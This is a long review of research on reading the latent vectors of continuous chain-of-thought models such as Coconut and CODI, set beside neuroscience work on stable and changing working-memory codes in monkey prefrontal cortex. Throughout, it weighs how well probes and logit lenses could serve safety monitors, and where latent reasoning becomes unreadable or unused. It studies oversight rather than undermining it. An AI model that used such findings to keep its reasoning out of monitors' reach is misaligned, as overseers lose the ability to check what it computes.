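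The number of reasoning steps is a more serious limit. The program found a solution for 99% of Coconut's correct two-step answers on GPT-2, but for only 38% of its correct five-step answers. For CODI on GPT-2, the figures were 85% and 20%.

### Finding a trace without an answer key

A monitor doesn't normally have the solution in advance. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method is to guess what each vector computes and then test the guess by editing the question.

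In one of their examples, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. When CODI on Llama solved this, the highest-ranked integer in the third latent vector was 17. The program tries combinations of the available numbers and finds two that give 17: 22 − 5, which is right, and 5 + 22 − 10, which makes no sense here. Changing 22 to 23 in the question doesn't distinguish them, because both then predict 18, which matches the vector. Changing 5 to 6 does distinguish them, because the subtraction predicts 16, the longer sum predicts 18, and the vector shows 16. The subtraction passes all three of its tests, and the longer sum passes one.

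The program finds 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390 in the same way, then links the steps into a trace. The last step passed only two of its three tests, so whether this trace counts as verified depends on how strict the monitor is.

On 460 suitable problems, the method found and verified a trace for 93% of the correct answers from GPT-2 trained with Coconut when each step had to pass one test, 84% with two and 67% with three. Its success rate was much lower on wrong answers, by up to 62 percentage points. A monitor could therefore treat a missing trace as a sign that the answer is less trustworthy.

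This is better evidence than finding a number in a list, because the number in the vector changes as a particular calculation predicts, which would rarely happen by coincidence. It still doesn't show that the model later uses the number, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that it does. The method also needs a small, known set of operations, results that fit in one token, and steps that trace back to distinct numbers in the question. Few of the things a safety monitor would want to catch meet these conditions.

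### Longer chains

School problems differ in many ways besides length, so they are a poor place to find out why longer solutions are harder to read. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small CODI models on a cleaner task. The model receives a list of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, starts with s₁ = x₁, and repeatedly computes

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means the remainder after dividing by 50. With inputs 7, 3 and 10, the intermediate result is 7 × 3 + 1 = 22, and the answer is the remainder of 221, which is 21.

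On problems with two calculations, the logit lens could read the intermediate result at all six latent steps. With three calculations, it could read both intermediate results. With four to 31 calculations, it could read only the last one or two intermediate results. Giving the model up to 20 latent steps didn't reliably make the earlier ones readable.

Liang and Pan argue that the model mostly doesn't need the early results, as opposed to computing them and storing them in a form the tools can't read. Suppose the last input is 10. Multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 50 can only give 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, so ten different values of the previous result lead to each answer, and the differences among those ten no longer matter. In general, a multiplier x merges d values into one, where d is the greatest common divisor of x and 50. Of the 49 possible nonzero multipliers,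 29 merge values. A long chain therefore usually contains a recent step that made much of the earlier history irrelevant, and a model can do well by using mainly the last few steps.

When the modulus is a prime such as 41 instead of 50, multiplying by a nonzero number never turns two different values into the same result, so the answer depends on all the earlier steps. If the model had kept a full record in some unreadable form, it should still have done well on this version. Instead, its accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable. Liang and Pan found the same pattern on a task without modular arithmetic, where they could directly set how many of the operations lose information. So when a probe cannot find an early intermediate result in these models, the most likely reason is that the model has taken a shortcut or failed at the task.

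### Changing the vectors

Liang and Pan also tested whether the readable intermediate results affect the model's answers. They corrupted the second input of a two-calculation problem, so that the model would get the intermediate result wrong, and then restored the original vector at one position. Restoring it at the marker that opens latent reasoning brought accuracy back to 100%. Restoring it at the first latent step recovered about 80% and at the second about 70% in the early layers, but restoring it at later steps recovered nothing, even though the intermediate result was just as readable there.

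The later copies may still be used. When Liang and Pan let the answer position read only one latent step, any one of the first four was enough to restore most of the accuracy. The model seems to store the number several times, and correcting one late copy does little while the earlier ones are still wrong.

The clearest causal evidence on arithmetic comes from a December 2025 experiment, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe's prompt-editing method builds on. The researchers tested a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B on word problems with two intermediate results, which the model kept in the third and fifth of its six latent vectors. They then overwrote those vectors with averages from other problems. Accuracy fell if the other problems had different intermediate results but didn't change if they had the same ones.

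They then blurred the numbers in the question by averaging the model's activity over many versions of the problem, and the model almost never answered correctly. Putting its original latent vectors back raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on the intact problems. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate results worked equally well. The vectors therefore seem to contribute mostly those intermediate results, but the model also computes a good deal directly from the question.

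Aswal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with activation patching. On arithmetic, restoring all the latent positions together recovered more of the original output than restoring any other set of positions, for both Coconut and CODI. Restoring a single position had a small effect. On ProsQA, restoring the latent positions had no effect.

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used a cruder test, zeroing one latent vector at a time. On arithmetic, this changed the final answer in around 10% to 20% of cases or more for several models. On commonsense questions, the answer mostly changed in less than 10% of cases. The effect depended on which step was zeroed and was smaller with stronger base models. Li and colleagues also traced how a change at one step affects later ones. Each step in written reasoning mainly affected the next, while early steps in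 the latent models often affected the last one directly. A monitor therefore can't assume that each vector contains everything relevant from the one before.

They also found that the same computation can look decided or undecided depending on how it is read. This problem arose with yes-or-no questions that a model answered differently from one attempt to the next. The model seemed committed to one answer from the early steps when they scored both answers with a fixed answer template, but a separate probe of the latent vectors showed substantial support for both until the last step.

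Evidence from larger models is weaker than its presentation suggests. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied Coconut and CODI on models of up to 8 billion parameters in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They call the latent vectors faithful encodings of the reasoning steps, partly because a linear map could align them with the vectors of written steps. But when they applied the output layer to the latent vectors, the top-ranked token matched the written step only 38% of the time.

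Their causal results are mixed too. Removing all the latent vectors changed only 10.7% of answers. Small targeted edits to an early vector changed 21.5% or 24.1%, depending on the type of edit. Chang and colleagues computed the stronger edit from the gradient of the correct answer, which gives the direction that would raise that answer's probability most. Any vector that influences the output usually has such a direction, whether or not it holds a reasoning step. Transplanting all the latent vectors from one problem into another changed only 2.5% of answers, while transplanting written reasoning changed 95.0%. They describe the latent transplant as a transfer of plans, but it should have changed far more answers if the vectors carried a plan that the model followed.

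### Rising accuracy, falling dependence

These experiments mostly examine finished models, but Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, saved copies of Coconut and CODI throughout training and tested each one on ProsQA. In questions with two possible answers, they changed a single rule so that the other answer became correct. This was possible for 405 of the 500 test questions, and a search program confirmed that each edit switched the correct answer. A model that follows the path through the rules should switch its answer too.

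Coconut on GPT-2 started out fairly well. Its training added a latent step every five epochs (passes through the training data). During the stages with two and three latent steps, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of its correct answers that switched after the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%, a decline that the accuracy curve did not show.

In the versions with the best validation scores, the share that switched was 72.5% for written reasoning, 16.6% for Coconut, 3.8% for CODI and 0.3% for a model trained to answer directly. CODI hardly responded to the edits at any point in training. The pattern for Coconut also appeared on Llama-3.2-1B, where the share that switched fell by 42.3 points over the same two stages.

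To check whether the edited questions had confused the models, Jin and colleagues edited 345 of the same questions in ways that left the correct answer unchanged. Accuracy on those was 96.8%, compared with 20.9% when the edit changed the answer. Replacing the latent vectors with random noise also had less and less effect as training went on, so Coconut seems to have gradually stopped using them on this task.

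Removing the written steps appears to be the cause. When Jin and colleagues kept Coconut at the two-step stage for six extra epochs, its response to the edits stayed level, then fell as soon as they moved to the next stage. For questions with three reasoning steps, the response fell most at the third stage, when training removed the last written step.

This doesn't happen on every task. Jin and colleagues trained separate Coconut models on two versions of the same school arithmetic problems. As training progressed, replacing the latent vectors with noise mattered less when the model chose between two answers, but more when it had to produce the number itself. A model choosing between two options can often rely on cues that have little to do with the calculation. The distractors and training runs also differed, so the answer format may not fully explain the result, but it fits the contrast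 between ProsQA and arithmetic in the other studies.

### What written training contributes to readability

So far, all the readable models have been small and have learned a narrow task from written solutions. If a model developed latent reasoning by itself, for example through reinforcement learning on final answers, its training would do less to encourage storing an intermediate result such as 30 in a form that its output layer turns into "30". Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their results may be an artefact of the training.

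Several experiments support this objection. Aswal and colleagues trained a control model on Coconut's curriculum but replaced the vectors that Coconut feeds back with fixed, learned tokens. The control had no latent loop, yet the logit lens found intermediate results in it more often overall than in CODI. A GPT-2 trained on ordinary written reasoning showed a similar pattern, while the original GPT-2 showed almost nothing. Readable numbers therefore don't prove that a model has a latent reasoning mechanism. Aswal and colleagues leave open where the numbers come from, but exposure to written solutions is an obvious candidate, since the models that showed the numbers, unlike the original GPT-2, had been trained on such solutions.

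Liang and Pan removed parts of CODI's training on their 31-calculation task. When they removed only the term that pulls the latent mode's activity towards the written mode's, the last intermediate results were still readable. When they also removed the training in writing out the steps, those results were no longer readable. In an earlier experiment, Shen and colleagues used a separate, fixed teacher and never trained the latent model to write steps. Its vectors also no longer decoded into anything meaningful, but its accuracy dropped from 43.7% to 27.1%, so it may have been doing less multi-step computation. Neither experiment produced the model the objection predicts, one that reasons well in vectors nobody can read.

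When the underlying model changed from GPT-2 to Llama-3.2-1B, the share of Coconut's answers for which Dilgren and Wiegreffe could verify a trace fell by up to 49 percentage points, while CODI's share changed by no more than 8. Both designs use written solutions, but CODI's training includes written reasoning to the end, whereas Coconut's curriculum phases it out. Larger models might therefore move away from readable codes once training no longer includes written reasoning.

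Their other results suggest that the larger model may do more of its computation while reading the question, leaving less to decode in its latent steps. Coconut on Llama needed only 22.5% of its latent steps before its arithmetic answer stopped changing, compared with 69.0% on GPT-2. Substituting average vectors lowered its accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 26.0 on GPT-2. The Llama version was also unusually weak, with 35.7% accuracy compared with a published 45.3%. With only two model sizes and one training run of each, we can't tell whether the larger model's latent steps are harder to read or just used less.

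If training on written reasoning makes latent vectors readable, developers could use it for that purpose. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) adds a training loss that requires the model to write out its reasoning from the latent vectors alone. The model has no access to the question while writing, so it can't solve the problem again and present that as an explanation. Jin and colleagues tried a simpler version on ProsQA, training each latent vector to predict the first token of the category that the replaced step would have reached.

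Such training ensures that the vectors contain a readable account of the steps, but it can't ensure that the answer depends on that account, because the model can still compute the answer from the question in another way. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, 30% of correct answers changed to the new correct answer after an edit when the model had the extra supervision, compared with 10% without it. The other 70% did not change to the new correct answer despite the supervision.

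## Codes that change over time in the prefrontal cortex

Neuroscientists use cross-temporal decoding to find out whether a code has changed. The method works just as well on the latent steps of a language model. They train a separate decoder on each moment of a trial and test each decoder on every moment. The scores form a square table called the cross-temporal matrix, with a row for each training moment and a column for each test moment. The diagonal holds the scores of decoders tested at the moment they were trained on.

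### How to read the matrix

Suppose a monkey has to remember "left" or "right". Along one direction in the space of firing rates, the average activity is +s for left and −s for right, with noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. The best decoder measures the activity along that direction and answers "left" if the result is positive. It is correct with probability Φ(s/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If s = 2σ, the decoder is correct 97.7% of the time.

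If the coding direction turns by an angle θ, the old decoder still reads the old direction, where the signal has shrunk to s cos θ, so its accuracy is Φ(2 cos θ). After a turn of 60 degrees, this is Φ(1), or 84.1%. After 90 degrees, it is 50%, which is chance. The activity still contains as much information as before, so a decoder trained at the new moment would again be right 97.7% of the time.

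The table shows the matrix for four moments when the code turns by 30 degrees from each moment to the next.

| Trained at | Tested at 1 | Tested at 2 | Tested at 3 | Tested at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment 1 | 97.7% | 95.8% | 84.1% | 50.0% |
| Moment 2 | 95.8% | 97.7% | 95.8% | 84.1% |
| Moment 3 | 84.1% | 95.8% | 97.7% | 95.8% |
| Moment 4 | 50.0% | 84.1% | 95.8% | 97.7% |

A changing code gives high scores on the diagonal that fall off to either side. A perfectly stable code would give 97.7% in all sixteen cells, which looks like a solid square when researchers plot the scores as colours. Mixtures of the two patterns are common. For example, if the code turned by 90 degrees after the first moment and then stayed fixed, moments 2 to 4 would form a square block of high scores, and the first row and column would be at 50% except in the corner cell they share.

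A code can change while scores off the diagonal stay high, since a turn of 30 degrees lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points. These scores can also fall without a turn. If the signal weakens from 2σ to σ, the old decoder's accuracy drops to 84.1%, the same as after a 60-degree turn. The diagonal scores differ between these two cases, because a new decoder reaches 97.7% after a turn but only 84.1% when the signal is weaker. Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, therefore count a code as changed between two moments only if the score across them is lower than both diagonal scores.

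A code can also be partly stable. For example, the turning signal could be accompanied by a second one of ±1.5σ in a fixed direction, at right angles to the plane in which the first one turns. A decoder trained at a single moment will use both signals, whose combined strength is √(2² + 1.5²)σ = 2.5σ, and will be right 99.4% of the time at that moment. Its accuracy drops to 81.6% after a quarter turn and to 24.2% after a half turn, when the turning part points the opposite way. But a decoder that reads only the fixed direction is right 93.3% of the time at every moment. A researcher can find that direction by training one decoder on moments from the whole turn, because the turning part then averages out. The matrix can therefore look like that of a changing code even when one unchanging decoder would do nearly as well as a separate one trained for each moment.

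### Rapid change, then a plateau

Stokes, Kusunoki and colleagues recorded 627 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys (*Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex*, 2013). The monkeys had learned to pair each of three cue pictures with a target picture. In each trial they saw a cue, then up to three wrong pictures, then the target, with delays in between. They earned a reward by moving their eyes to the target's location when it disappeared.

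Decoders trained on activity from 100 to 150 milliseconds after the cue appeared could identify the cue only from activity between about 100 and 200 milliseconds. After that they performed at chance, but decoders trained afresh at each time point did best at around 230 milliseconds and stayed accurate into the delay, so the information remained after the early pattern had vanished. Decoders trained at 200 to 250 milliseconds worked over a somewhat wider window, and those trained at 400 to 450 milliseconds kept working in the delay, when the neurons' average firing had largely returned to its level before the cue.

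The delay pattern didn't resemble the neurons' response to the cue, so they were not simply sustaining that response. It also didn't resemble their later response to the target. Stokes and colleagues suggest that the cue briefly reconfigures the network so that it will respond correctly to the next picture. But the task requires the monkey to get from one picture to another mentally, and some of the change might reflect that step rather than how the brain stores an item.

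Spaak and colleagues therefore reanalysed recordings from four monkeys in three experiments that used the classic task of remembering where a spot appeared. The first experiment had 698 neurons, four possible locations and a delay of 3 seconds. The second had 139 neurons, eight locations and an unpredictable delay of up to 8.1 seconds. The third had 101 neurons, and the monkeys did an attention task at the same time. For each pair of locations, the researchers calculated the difference in each neuron's firing, then measured how well these differences correlated between two halves of the trials, at the same moment or at different ones.

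In all three experiments, the code changed while the spot was visible and shortly afterwards. In the first two, it then became stable about 1 second and 0.8 seconds, respectively, after the spot appeared. This appears in the plots as a ridge along the diagonal that opens into a square plateau. In the second experiment, the code was stable even though the average firing rate was back at baseline for most of the delay, so a monitor that measured only overall activity would have falsely indicated that the memory was gone.

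The early change in the code had two causes. First, some neurons switched their preferred location. In the first experiment, 83 of the 324 location-selective neurons did so, mostly between phases of the task. Within the delay, 5% switched, which is what chance alone would produce. In the second experiment, 18% switched within the delay, mostly in the first 0.6 seconds, though that experiment used eight locations instead of four, which makes a switch easier to detect. Second, neurons began contributing to the code at different times, in an order that was consistent across trials. When Spaak and colleagues simulated a population in which no neuron could switch, the code still changed considerably, so the staggered timing was an important cause.

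The relations between the patterns for different locations were much more stable than the patterns themselves. In the second experiment, Spaak and colleagues measured the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of locations, once while the spot was visible and once during the delay. The two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.91. A rotation would have this effect, since it moves the points but preserves the distances between them. In principle, someone who knew the new patterns for a few locations could work out what the others should be. But the correlation is less surprising than it sounds, because the spots lay on a circle, and any code that represents neighbouring spots by similar patterns will produce roughly the same distances.

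### Stable subspaces and distractors

Murray, Bernacchia and colleagues (2017), in *Stable population coding for working memory coexists with heterogeneous neural dynamics*, looked for a fixed component like the one in the example above. The activity of individual prefrontal neurons varied strongly over the delay, so they averaged each neuron's activity over the whole delay for each stimulus and looked for the few directions along which these averages differed most. These directions form a subspace in which the population represented the remembered stimulus stably. A downstream brain area, or a researcher, could read the memory there with the same weights throughout the delay.

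The delay in that experiment was uninterrupted, but *Time-invariant working memory representations in the presence of code-morphing* (Parthasarathy, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes one with a distractor partway through. Two monkeys saw a red square, waited 1 second, saw a green square somewhere else (the distractor), waited another second, and then had to look at where the red square had been. The researchers recorded 256 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex. The group had already reported in 2017 that the distractor changes the code. The red square's location could be decoded in both delays, and the code was stable within each, but a decoder trained on one delay did much worse on the other. The monkeys still remembered the location, so whatever part of their brain guided the eye movement either coped with the change or used a different signal.

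To look for information that survived the distractor, Parthasarathy and colleagues searched for a matrix U that projects the activity into a smaller space and minimises

‖U(D₁ − D₂)‖ − (β/2)(‖U D̄₁‖ + ‖U D̄₂‖)

Here D₁ and D₂ contain the activity for each location late in the first and second delay, and D̄₁ and D̄₂ are the same data with the mean subtracted. The first term is small when the activity for each location is similar in both delays. The other terms reward differences between locations. Without them, the search could minimize the first term by projecting everything to zero. The parameter β, set to 0.1, determines the balance between the two aims. The search reduced 58 dimensions to eight.

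It worked. With seven locations, guessing would give 14%. Decoders trained and tested in the same delay scored about 70% in the full space and 68% to 70% in the subspace, so little was lost. Within the subspace, a decoder trained on one delay did about as well on the other. (In one direction the remaining difference came close to statistical significance.)

A search designed to find stability might find it in any data, so Parthasarathy and colleagues ran controls. When they shuffled the location labels in the second delay, the same search found only a subspace that held little information and in which the code still changed. The real subspace was also stable while the distractor was visible, a period not used in the search, and a subspace fitted to four of the locations worked for the other three. But the real subspace's stability did not extend back to the appearance of the red square or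 the first half-second of the first delay.

These results depend heavily on which time points the researcher includes. When Parthasarathy and colleagues applied the averaging method from Murray's study to their own data, they found a subspace that was stable until the distractor appeared, then changed with the rest of the code. Testing that subspace only on uninterrupted delays would not have revealed that a distractor could change it.

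It is also unclear whether the brain uses the stable subspace. When the monkeys made mistakes, the subspace contained less information about the target, as expected if their behaviour relied on it. But the dimensions outside the subspace also contained less information on those trials, and the two declines did not differ significantly. Parthasarathy and colleagues acknowledge that these results are not enough to link the subspace directly to behaviour. A direct test would alter activity inside or outside the subspace and observe the effect on other brain areas, but they considered this impossible with the stimulation methods of the time.

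The patterns for different locations moved roughly in parallel after the distractor, which helps to explain why a stable subspace exists. If every pattern shifts by the same amount in the same direction, the differences between them stay the same, and a decoder can ignore the shift by reading only directions at right angles to it. In a simulation by Parthasarathy and colleagues, an extra input unrelated to the remembered location reproduced the change. This input could correspond to reward expectation or movement preparation. *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation* (2020) supports the second possibility, since it reports separate subspaces for the remembered target and for movement preparation in the same prefrontal network. Because the correct movement goes to the remembered location, a decoder for that location can easily pick up a mixture of the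 memory and the movement preparation. Some of what looks like a change in one item's code may therefore be a second variable with the same value.

### Why would a brain change its code?

One explanation for changing codes is that they help to load information into memory efficiently, even though whatever reads the memory has to cope with the changes. Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding*, trained artificial networks to hold one of six cues through a delay, and also optimised each network's starting activity. The optimal starting activity was nearly at right angles to the pattern the network eventually settled into.

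A network of two neurons shows how this can help. At each step, the first neuron's activity a becomes a + 2b, and the second's, b, becomes b/2. The first neuron keeps its value when the second is silent, so it serves as the memory. An input of 1 to the first neuron stays at 1. The same input to the second neuron raises the first neuron's activity to 2 after one step, then 3, then 3.5, approaching 4 as the second neuron's activity decays to zero. The input that produces the strongest final memory for its size is one part to the first neuron and four parts to the second, which is 76 degrees away from the direction of the memory. A decoder trained on the final activity, when only the first neuron is active, would therefore read the early activity badly.

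This amplification requires one-way influence. In a network with symmetric connections, where each neuron affects another exactly as strongly as the other affects it, activity at right angles to the persistent pattern stays at right angles and contributes nothing to it. Consistent with this, Stroud and colleagues found that restricting the starting activity to the directions of the persistent patterns worsened memory in the unconstrained networks but not in the symmetric ones. Restricting it to directions at right angles to those patterns worsened memory only in the symmetric networks. Traditional models of working memory, which show a stable code from the beginning, used symmetric connections largely because these are easier to analyse. Cortical connections are unlikely to be symmetric.

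The theory fits the timing in the monkeys, where the code changes early and is stable later. Stroud and colleagues report that monkey prefrontal recordings also show the signatures it predicts. The theory doesn't explain why a settled code should change again when a distractor appears.

The code may change over time to protect a memory from new input. Suppose an animal sees two lines, one after the other, in the same place. The second line reaches the same neurons through the same connections as the first, so we would expect it to overwrite the memory of the first. In *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables*, Cueva, Ardalan and colleagues (2021) trained networks of 100 units to remember the angles of two such lines. The networks held the two angles in orthogonal subspaces. Many units changed which angle they preferred, which moved the memory of the first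 line out of the subspace that the second line would enter. Cueva and colleagues argue that a memory system generally needs such changes when several inputs enter it through shared connections.

Zahorodnii, Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues measured this protection in *Overcoming sensory-memory interference in working memory circuits* (2025), using networks that had to remember a direction and ignore a distractor. The connections that carry input to each unit stay the same, but the directions the units prefer shift during the delay, so the effects of a new input on the memory largely cancel out. In 20 trained networks, this shift reduced new input's effect on the memory to about 6% of its original strength.

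They also built networks by hand that ignored distractors without changing their code. One had a gate that closed after the first item entered. Another had internal connections so strong that later input barely changed its memory. So a changing code is sufficient to protect a memory but not necessary, at least when there is only one item to remember. Storing a second item is harder than ignoring it, because the network has to admit the new input, so these two designs don't settle Cueva's more general argument. A combination of gating and neurons that reverse their preference best fitted recordings from MST, a visual area of the monkey brain.

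Libby and Buschman found a related mechanism in 2021 in mice, in the auditory cortex rather than the prefrontal cortex, while the animals listened to learned sequences of sounds. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Brain Rotates Memories to Save Them From New Sensations* (2021), some neurons responded in the same way during a sound and in the memory of it, while others reversed their preference between sounds. To see why this rotates the code, suppose two neurons both fire more for sound A than for sound B, so the difference between the sounds is (1, 1). If the second neuron then reverses its preference, the difference becomes (1, −1), which is at right angles to the first. New sounds are still encoded along (1, 1), so they don't interfere with the memory, which is now held along (1, −1). In Libby and Buschman's models, this mechanism required fewer neurons and less energy than the alternatives.

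### How stable is an ordinary delay?

Prefrontal codes change in the first few hundred milliseconds, and a distractor can also change them. Researchers disagree about the rest of an uninterrupted delay, where the textbook account predicts stable activity. In that account, neurons that prefer the same location excite each other and inhibit neurons with different preferences, so a bump of activity sustains itself after the spot disappears. The bump should drift a little at random, and the memory should drift with it. Curtis and Sprague cite supporting recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex. When the delay activity leaned slightly clockwise or anticlockwise of the target, the monkey's later error tended to lean the same way. That is hard to explain if the sustained activity is only a side effect.

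The plateaus in Spaak and colleagues' work and the subspace in Murray's study also favour a mostly stable code. So does a study by Calangiu, Kollmorgen and colleagues (2025), who found that the strongest representations of choices in the monkey's dorsolateral prefrontal cortex encode past actions instead of planned ones. These representations seemed largely fixed across tasks, types of behaviour and periods of learning.

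*Neuronal population coding of perceived and memorized visual features* (Mendoza-Halliday and Martinez-Trujillo, 2017) provides the most useful evidence on the other side. It reports recordings from 272 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys that had to match the direction of moving dots. In some trials the dots stayed on the screen, and in others they disappeared, so the monkey had to remember the direction for 1.2 to 2 seconds. In both cases, decoders beat chance at virtually every combination of training and test moments from about 240 milliseconds after the dots appeared to the end of the delay, which suggests some stability in the code. However, the code was less stable when the monkey had to remember the direction. A decoder's accuracy at another moment did not differ significantly from its accuracy at the moment it was trained on for 70% of the moments in the delay when the dots were visible,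 but for only 33% when the direction had to be remembered.

Both descriptions are correct, and much of the dispute comes from choosing one of them. In the worked example, after the code has turned by 60 degrees, the old decoder is 84.1% accurate, far above chance but far below the 97.7% of a new decoder. The code is stable if the test is whether the old decoder still works, and changing if the test is whether it works as well as a new one. The 33% is also not an absolute measure of stability, because larger samples would make smaller differences significant. The comparison with the visible dots is more informative because it used the same neurons and the same test. It suggests that the code for a remembered direction is less stable than the code for one the monkey can see.

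Whether a code looks static or changes over time may also depend on which cells the electrodes reach. In *Static and dynamic coding in distinct cell types during associative learning* (2023), Ceccarelli, Ferrucci and colleagues found a static code in monkey prefrontal cells that were probably pyramidal cells, the main excitatory type, and a changing code in probable interneurons, which mostly act locally. As the monkeys learned the associations, the interneurons' code became static too. Brain areas also differ. In a spatial attention task reviewed in *Beyond the brain-computer interface* (2022), a decoder trained at one moment kept working at others in the frontal eye fields, but not in a parietal area called LIP.

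Some findings appear to conflict only because activity can change while the code stays the same. Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2020), in *Drifting codes within a stable coding scheme for working memory*, used EEG to record people's responses to a neutral flash at different times in a delay. The responses changed clearly over time, but the coding scheme for the remembered angle did not. Activity can drift a long way without making an item harder to read, as long as the drift preserves the differences between items, as in the monkeys' parallel shifts after a distractor.

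For an uninterrupted delay, the evidence favours a code that settles within about a second and then changes slowly enough for one decoder to remain useful, though often not the best available. Most of this evidence comes from averages over many trials, often of neurons recorded on different days. Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, recorded large groups of monkey prefrontal neurons simultaneously and examined single trials. The neurons alternated between "On" states, in which their firing carried information about the remembered item, and "Off" states, in which they lost this selectivity and fired at their spontaneous level. If the Off states come at different times in different trials, averaging hides them and makes the signal look weaker but continuous. A matrix built from such averages could show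 a perfect square block even though a decoder could read little from the spikes at many moments in any one trial.

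## Whether the code changes from step to step in latent reasoning models

In a cross-temporal matrix for CODI or Coconut, the rows and columns are the six latent steps. For a looped model, they are the loops, or the layers inside a loop. Averaging over trials can hide the On and Off states of a monkey's neurons, but researchers don't need to average with these models because they can record the whole vector on every problem.

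There is also reason to expect stable codes, because CODI and Huginn apply the same weights at every step. If the model uses Carmen's 30 at step 3 and again at step 6, the same weights have to extract it both times, which is easiest if the 30 is stored the same way. But the same weights can process two vectors very differently, so a model could store the 30 one way at odd steps and another way at even steps, as CODI may do.

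### CODI's odd and even steps

In *Scratchpad Thinking* (2025), Goyal and colleagues report that CODI alternates between storing numbers in even-numbered latent steps and computing with them in odd-numbered ones. They found that interfering with numerical features did the most damage at the even steps. When they forced the model to answer early, its accuracy jumped after the odd steps.

In *neverix's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, neverix reports that during this cycle the logit lens's top-ranked token is an intermediate result at odd steps and what looks like a random character at even steps. In the GPT-2 version of CODI, each even step attends most strongly to the step before it, and later steps that need the result attend to the even step instead of the odd step that computed it. If this is right, the 30 is readable when the model computes it, but the model then copies it into a form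 the logit lens can't read and uses that copy in later arithmetic.

That would be a changing code with only two formats. The cross-temporal matrix would look like a checkerboard, with high scores where the training and test steps are both odd or both even.

Other experiments on CODI don't quite fit this. In the December 2025 experiment on a Llama version, overwriting the third or fifth vector lowered accuracy, but overwriting any other vector had no effect. If the fourth vector had held the only working copy of the first result, overwriting it should have caused errors. The model may instead have fetched the number from the cache at an earlier step. The studies may also number the steps differently. CODI produces a vector at the opening marker before the six latent steps, and starting the count there would swap the odd and even steps.

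Aswal and colleagues found the alternation in Coconut and in a GPT-2 trained on ordinary written reasoning, though its strength and timing differed. It is therefore also not specific to CODI.

The alternation between storing and computing steps doesn't appear in the small CODI models that Liang and Pan trained on two-calculation problems. The logit lens gave the intermediate result an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71 at the six latent steps. The lens decodes every step in the same way, so at least part of the code must have kept the same format throughout. The alternation may be absent because these models had only one intermediate result to hold.

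### Lenses fitted on some steps and applied to others

A LessWrong post, *Latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on CODI*, directly tests transfer between steps. It reports separate tuned lenses for the Llama version of CODI, fitted on ordinary text, all the latent steps, the even steps, the odd steps, and steps 3 and 5 only. In the post's main example, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and each member then recruits 2 more. The plain logit lens showed the intermediate results, 8 and 16.

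The lens fitted on the even steps produced mostly words and line breaks. The lens fitted on the odd steps produced only numbers, even when applied to the vector from before latent reasoning began. It also showed a 10, which the post takes to be the final answer, while the lens fitted on steps 3 and 5 did not. (The correct answer is 24, so the 10 is probably a mistake by the model, such as 3 + 5 + 2.)

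The lenses would probably behave this way even if odd and even steps used the same code. A tuned lens is trained to match the output of the model's last layer at the same position. At even steps that output is rarely a number, so a lens trained there learns not to produce numbers, whichever step it is later applied to. A probe for the 30 wouldn't have this problem, because its labels come from the arithmetic problem and not from the model's output.

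The lens fitted on ordinary text worked better than the lenses fitted on latent steps. This suggests that CODI's vectors stay close to the format the model uses for text, which would make sense given its training on written solutions. But the lenses were fitted on only 500 examples, and most of the comparison comes from a single problem.

### Vectors that move and subspaces that turn

Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, studied the path the vectors take without decoding their contents. They ran GPT-2 versions of CODI and Coconut on 8,792 school problems and measured the length of each move, ‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖, and the cosine between each move and the one before it. A cosine of 1 means the vector keeps moving in the same direction, and −1 means it reverses.

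CODI's vectors moved a similar distance at each step, mostly reversing the direction of the previous move, and fell into two dense clusters. Coconut's vectors spread out from the centre as the steps went on. Around the third step, they turned roughly at right angles to their previous move, then went back to reversing direction. Duraipandian and colleagues call CODI stable and Coconut unstable.

The reversals in CODI are consistent with a model that alternates between two formats, but negative cosines alone are weak evidence of this. If all the odd vectors were at one point and all the even vectors at another, the cosine would be exactly −1. But it would also be negative, at about −0.5, if the vectors were drawn at random from a single distribution, because a vector far out on one side is usually followed by a more central one.

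The vector can also move without the code changing. Suppose the move from odd to even steps were the same for every problem. The path would reverse at each step, but one probe could still read the 30 throughout, as with the monkeys' parallel shifts after a distractor.

Aswal and colleagues address the question more directly, because they tracked only the directions that affect the answer. At each latent step, they found the subspace in which small changes most affect the model's loss. They then compared the subspaces of neighbouring steps by averaging the squared cosines of the angles between them. This average is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. A single direction that turns by 60 degrees scores 0.25.

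On ProsQA, where the models hardly use their latent steps, the subspaces stayed nearly the same. On arithmetic, Coconut's subspaces overlapped moderately from step to step, while CODI's rotated sharply at each step. This is the best geometric evidence that a monitor would need a new probe for each of CODI's steps. But the subspace could also rotate because the content changes rather than the code. If one step uses the 30 and the next uses the 40, the answer will depend on different directions at each step, even if the code for each number stays the same.

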